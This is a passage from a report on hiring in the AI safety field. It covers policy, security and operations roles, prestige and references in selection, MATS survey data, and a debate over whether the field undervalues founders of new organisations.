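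Labs recruit from other fields when they need knowledge that software engineers don't have. Digital Watch's *AI safety push sees Anthropic and OpenAI recruit explosives specialists* reported that Anthropic wanted a policy specialist to set limits on how its models answer questions about chemical weapons and explosives. OpenAI was looking for researchers and someone to forecast threats from frontier models. An experienced weapons specialist may face few rivals for a job like Anthropic's.

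Some nonprofit research jobs are more like a tournament than others. The finalists in Hobbhahn's 2023 hiring round at Apollo Research were in a tournament, but applicants for METR's long-open research post may have mainly needed to meet METR's standard rather than outdo each other. A nonprofit can also add positions fairly quickly if it finds both a grant and a supervisor.

### Policy and security

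Policy hiring is split into many separate contests, because jobs often depend on applicants' location and citizenship. An American lawyer in Washington and a Belgian one in Brussels will rarely compete for the same government post. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that some government posts also require a degree in law or policy. Each contest may therefore have few eligible applicants, even if many people want to work on AI policy.

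Employers told MATS that technically strong candidates often don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials make rules. People can learn some of this from books, but they usually learn when to press an issue and how to work with people from both parties through experience in or around government. The employers therefore recommended placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks instead of having them write policy papers on their own.

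Government posts can be scarce because budgets limit their number, and still be hard to fill because few people qualify. MATS interviewed fewer policy employers than technical ones, and Zurek found almost no current public information about whom policy organisations need. Policy's place in the middle of the table is therefore mostly a guess.

Security staff protect models and computer systems from theft and attack. Zurek cites an analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board in which nearly half the jobs at AI labs required information security skills. She found very few programmes that train people for this part of AI safety. A good security engineer can find well-paid work in almost any industry, so losing one AI safety job does them relatively little harm.

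A security job may attract many applicants but few who can do it. *the factory gate fallacy* is an essay by Zurek, a hiring manager who has read almost 1,000 CVs and interviewed more than 100 security engineers over a decade. Zurek struggled to fill a post even though candidates were also finding the market difficult. Some applicants were frauds, including people who read their interview answers from a teleprompter. The essay is about security hiring in general, and AI safety employers may find it easier to hire. Zurek was also unsure how demand would change now that AI models can do some security work.

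### Why operations posts stay empty

The sharpest contrast in the field is between research posts and all other posts. In spring 2026, people who run AI safety training programmes reported that many research posts attract dozens of qualified applicants. They said that posts for generalists who run many kinds of projects, such as programme managers, recruiters and chiefs of staff, often draw hundreds of applications but no more than five qualified applicants, and sometimes none.

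They based this on two years of running programmes, their own hiring and conversations with about 30 senior leaders. Some of the evidence is anecdotal, and they didn't list the posts or count the applicants. They were also launching a programme for generalists, which gave them a reason to stress the shortage. Zurek heard much the same, but she warns that much of the published evidence comes from the same few people and organisations.

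"Qualified" may also mean something different for the two groups. For generalist posts, it meant being competent, caring strongly about the field's mission and knowing a fair amount about AI safety. If 300 people apply, one in ten is good enough at the job, and one in ten knows and cares enough about the field, only about three people will have both qualities, assuming the two are unrelated. An employer that could teach the second quality would have 30 candidates.

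The shortage depends heavily on whether employers are right to ask for so much familiarity with the field. Experienced professionals who had tried to enter AI safety told interviewers that employers often couldn't make sense of careers in other industries. Some people involved in hiring described questions that favour candidates who have attended the right events or know the field's vocabulary. One senior applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

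Zurek wrote that almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders exist outside AI safety. When a reader questioned this, Zurek explained that such people exist but are hard to find, because they have no shared professional community and their job titles rarely mention fieldbuilding. A good recruiter could probably reduce that problem. Another commenter found the original claim astonishing, since labour unions, religious groups and environmental organisations have been building movements for generations. The Sierra Club, for example, is more than 130 years old and has about four million members. The commenter suggested that AI safety employers might be looking in the wrong places.

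Employers have a reasonable case too. One experienced hiring manager argued that it is much easier to teach a technical person to manage than to teach a manager enough about the research to set priorities. Knowing the research matters more for someone choosing which research to support than for someone running payroll. Several people involved in hiring thought a capable senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, but a former organiser of an AI safety group doubted this unless the person had a lot of individual mentoring.

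Employers could test this by hiring some operations staff without a background in the field and, after six months, comparing their work with that of staff who have one. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. For now, employers often have to choose between young people who know the field and experienced people who don't.

Training programmes have fewer places for generalists than for researchers. According to the spring account, about seven fellowships for people who don't do research take around 300 fellows a year, while roughly 20 research fellowships take 2,000 to 2,500. But the same account puts the existing workforce at a few hundred people outside research and a few thousand researchers, so the field may not be training generalists at a much lower rate relative to their numbers. If there are only about 600 technical researchers, as McAleese counted, the rate for generalists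 is much lower than the rate for researchers.

People who organise university AI safety groups would be natural recruits, but Zurek notes that most want to become researchers. They often study computer science, and research usually pays better.

Employers would fill more of these posts if they relaxed their requirements. In a tournament, the number of winners is fixed, so lowering the requirements would not add any.

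### University prestige and personal references

The best evidence on prestige in the faculty market comes from *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which covers 295,089 tenured and tenure-track professors at 368 PhD-granting US universities between 2011 and 2020. The researchers used where each professor earned their doctorate and where they worked to map which universities hire whose graduates.

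In one study, 20.4% of universities had trained 80% of the professors with US doctorates, and eight universities had trained about a fifth. Professors from universities that had trained few professors were also nearly twice as likely to leave the profession in a given year, so the concentration increased after hiring.

These percentages don't measure a graduate's odds of becoming a professor, because a university that awards more PhDs would train more professors even if employers ignored where candidates studied. Universities with more faculty produce more future professors, but Wapman and colleagues found that differences in size could not explain the inequality.

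Concentration also doesn't prove that employers are unfair, as Miuccio, Liu and colleagues (2017) argue in *Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection*. A high bar can turn a moderate difference in average ability into a large gap in hiring. Suppose graduates of prestigious universities are 0.9 standard deviations better on average than other graduates, and ability is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups. If 2.3% of the other graduates are good enough for a post, 13.6% of those from prestigious universities are, which is about six times the share. This example assumes a difference in ability, though, and richer universities may have created some of it by giving their students better equipment and supervision.

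AI safety employers put more weight on who has worked with a candidate, and MATS tells applicants that the strongest candidates have "credible references".

MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that mentors ranked 19.6% of the programme's applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of the rest. The first group made up 11% of applicants but 26% of the people on ranked lists. Having such a referee may be a sign that the applicant has already done relevant work, so the reference itself may not explain the whole difference. Among empirical-track applicants who reached mentor review, having such a referee only weakly predicted who got ranked.

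It is less clear that these references predict good work. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* looked at 86 fellows from an earlier round. Mentors rated those with a referee from an AI safety organisation 7.65 out of 10 on average, and the others 7.31. In a smaller sample of 59 for whom MATS also had reviewers' scores, the type of referee did not improve predictions of mentors' ratings beyond what those scores provided. All of these fellows had been admitted, which makes any difference harder to detect.

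Former fellows value the connections. When MATS asked alumni in a 2025 survey how the programme had helped them, they most often named better research or technical skills (32 mentions), but many also named a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Alumni chose whether to answer, so happier ones may have been more likely to respond.

A reference can be a fairer way to judge an applicant than a university's name, because the referee has seen the person work. But it only helps people who have already worked with somebody well known. An applicant in a city without an AI safety organisation may have had no chance to do that.

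Nobody has measured whether jobs in AI safety are as concentrated as faculty posts. MATS and GovAI account for 52% of the people in Clay's data, but this mostly reflects the size of the two programmes and which programmes Clay included. A proper comparison would need a list of everyone working in the field, with their universities, fellowships and mentors. It could show whether a few mentors trained most of the staff, and whether their former fellows get jobs more often than equally good people who trained elsewhere.

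### The argument about founders

Founders can create posts instead of competing for them. Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) argued that the field should therefore give them more status and support. Kidd thought researchers often get more respect and better pay than founders, and that the cautious people drawn to AI safety tend to dislike the risks of starting an organisation. Podcasts, career advisers and funders also focus more on individual researchers. Kidd wanted more interviews with founders, grants for new organisations, and networks connecting founders with advisers and investors.

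Kidd acknowledged that he had a conflict of interest, because he helps run a training organisation, and that he had less evidence than he would have liked. He estimated that applications from mentors to MATS were growing by 50% a year, but the number of people doing research by only 25%. At 25% a year, the field would be about six times larger after eight years. Kidd hoped it would be 10 to 100 times larger by then, which would take growth of 33% to 78% a year. If the whole field is already growing by 30 to 40% a year, as McAleese's counts suggest, it could come close to the lower target or pass it at its current rate.

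A new organisation can also add fewer posts than its staff list suggests. Suppose one hires three senior researchers and nine juniors, and the seniors' previous employers can't replace them. If each senior supervised three juniors elsewhere in the field, the field gains no posts. If the seniors worked in the field but supervised no one, it gains nine. It gains all twelve only if the seniors come from outside the field.

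The critic at Lightcone Infrastructure who doubted MATS's standards also challenged Kidd's argument. The critic agreed that more people should start organisations, but pointed out that Anthropic and other large employers can already absorb many researchers, so people could join them if growth were the only aim. Kidd doubted that a great founder would expand safety research more by joining a lab than by starting a research group or training programme.

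They also disagreed about whether rapid growth would lower standards. Kidd thought grantmakers and selective programmes could keep out weak applicants. The critic expected rejected people to learn how to look good, or to press for lower standards, until it was hard to tell who was good. Kidd had felt little such pressure at MATS, though he acknowledged it might come later.

The critic also worried that young founders would choose whatever sells, such as training material that helps labs make their models more capable. Kidd knew of only two such companies that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that he thought had helped. The critic replied that this business had only recently become profitable and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear. Another commenter thought that founders' influence on others is easy to overestimate, because it is hard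 to keep a team on the most important problems when easier ones are available.

To reduce these risks, the critic wanted founders to show good judgement by publishing their ideas first, or by learning from someone who does. Kidd welcomed more public pitches but didn't think every founder needed to publish original research. Since most founders need a reputation in research to attract funding, someone with a talent for building organisations may have to win a fellowship place before anyone will pay them to create new jobs.
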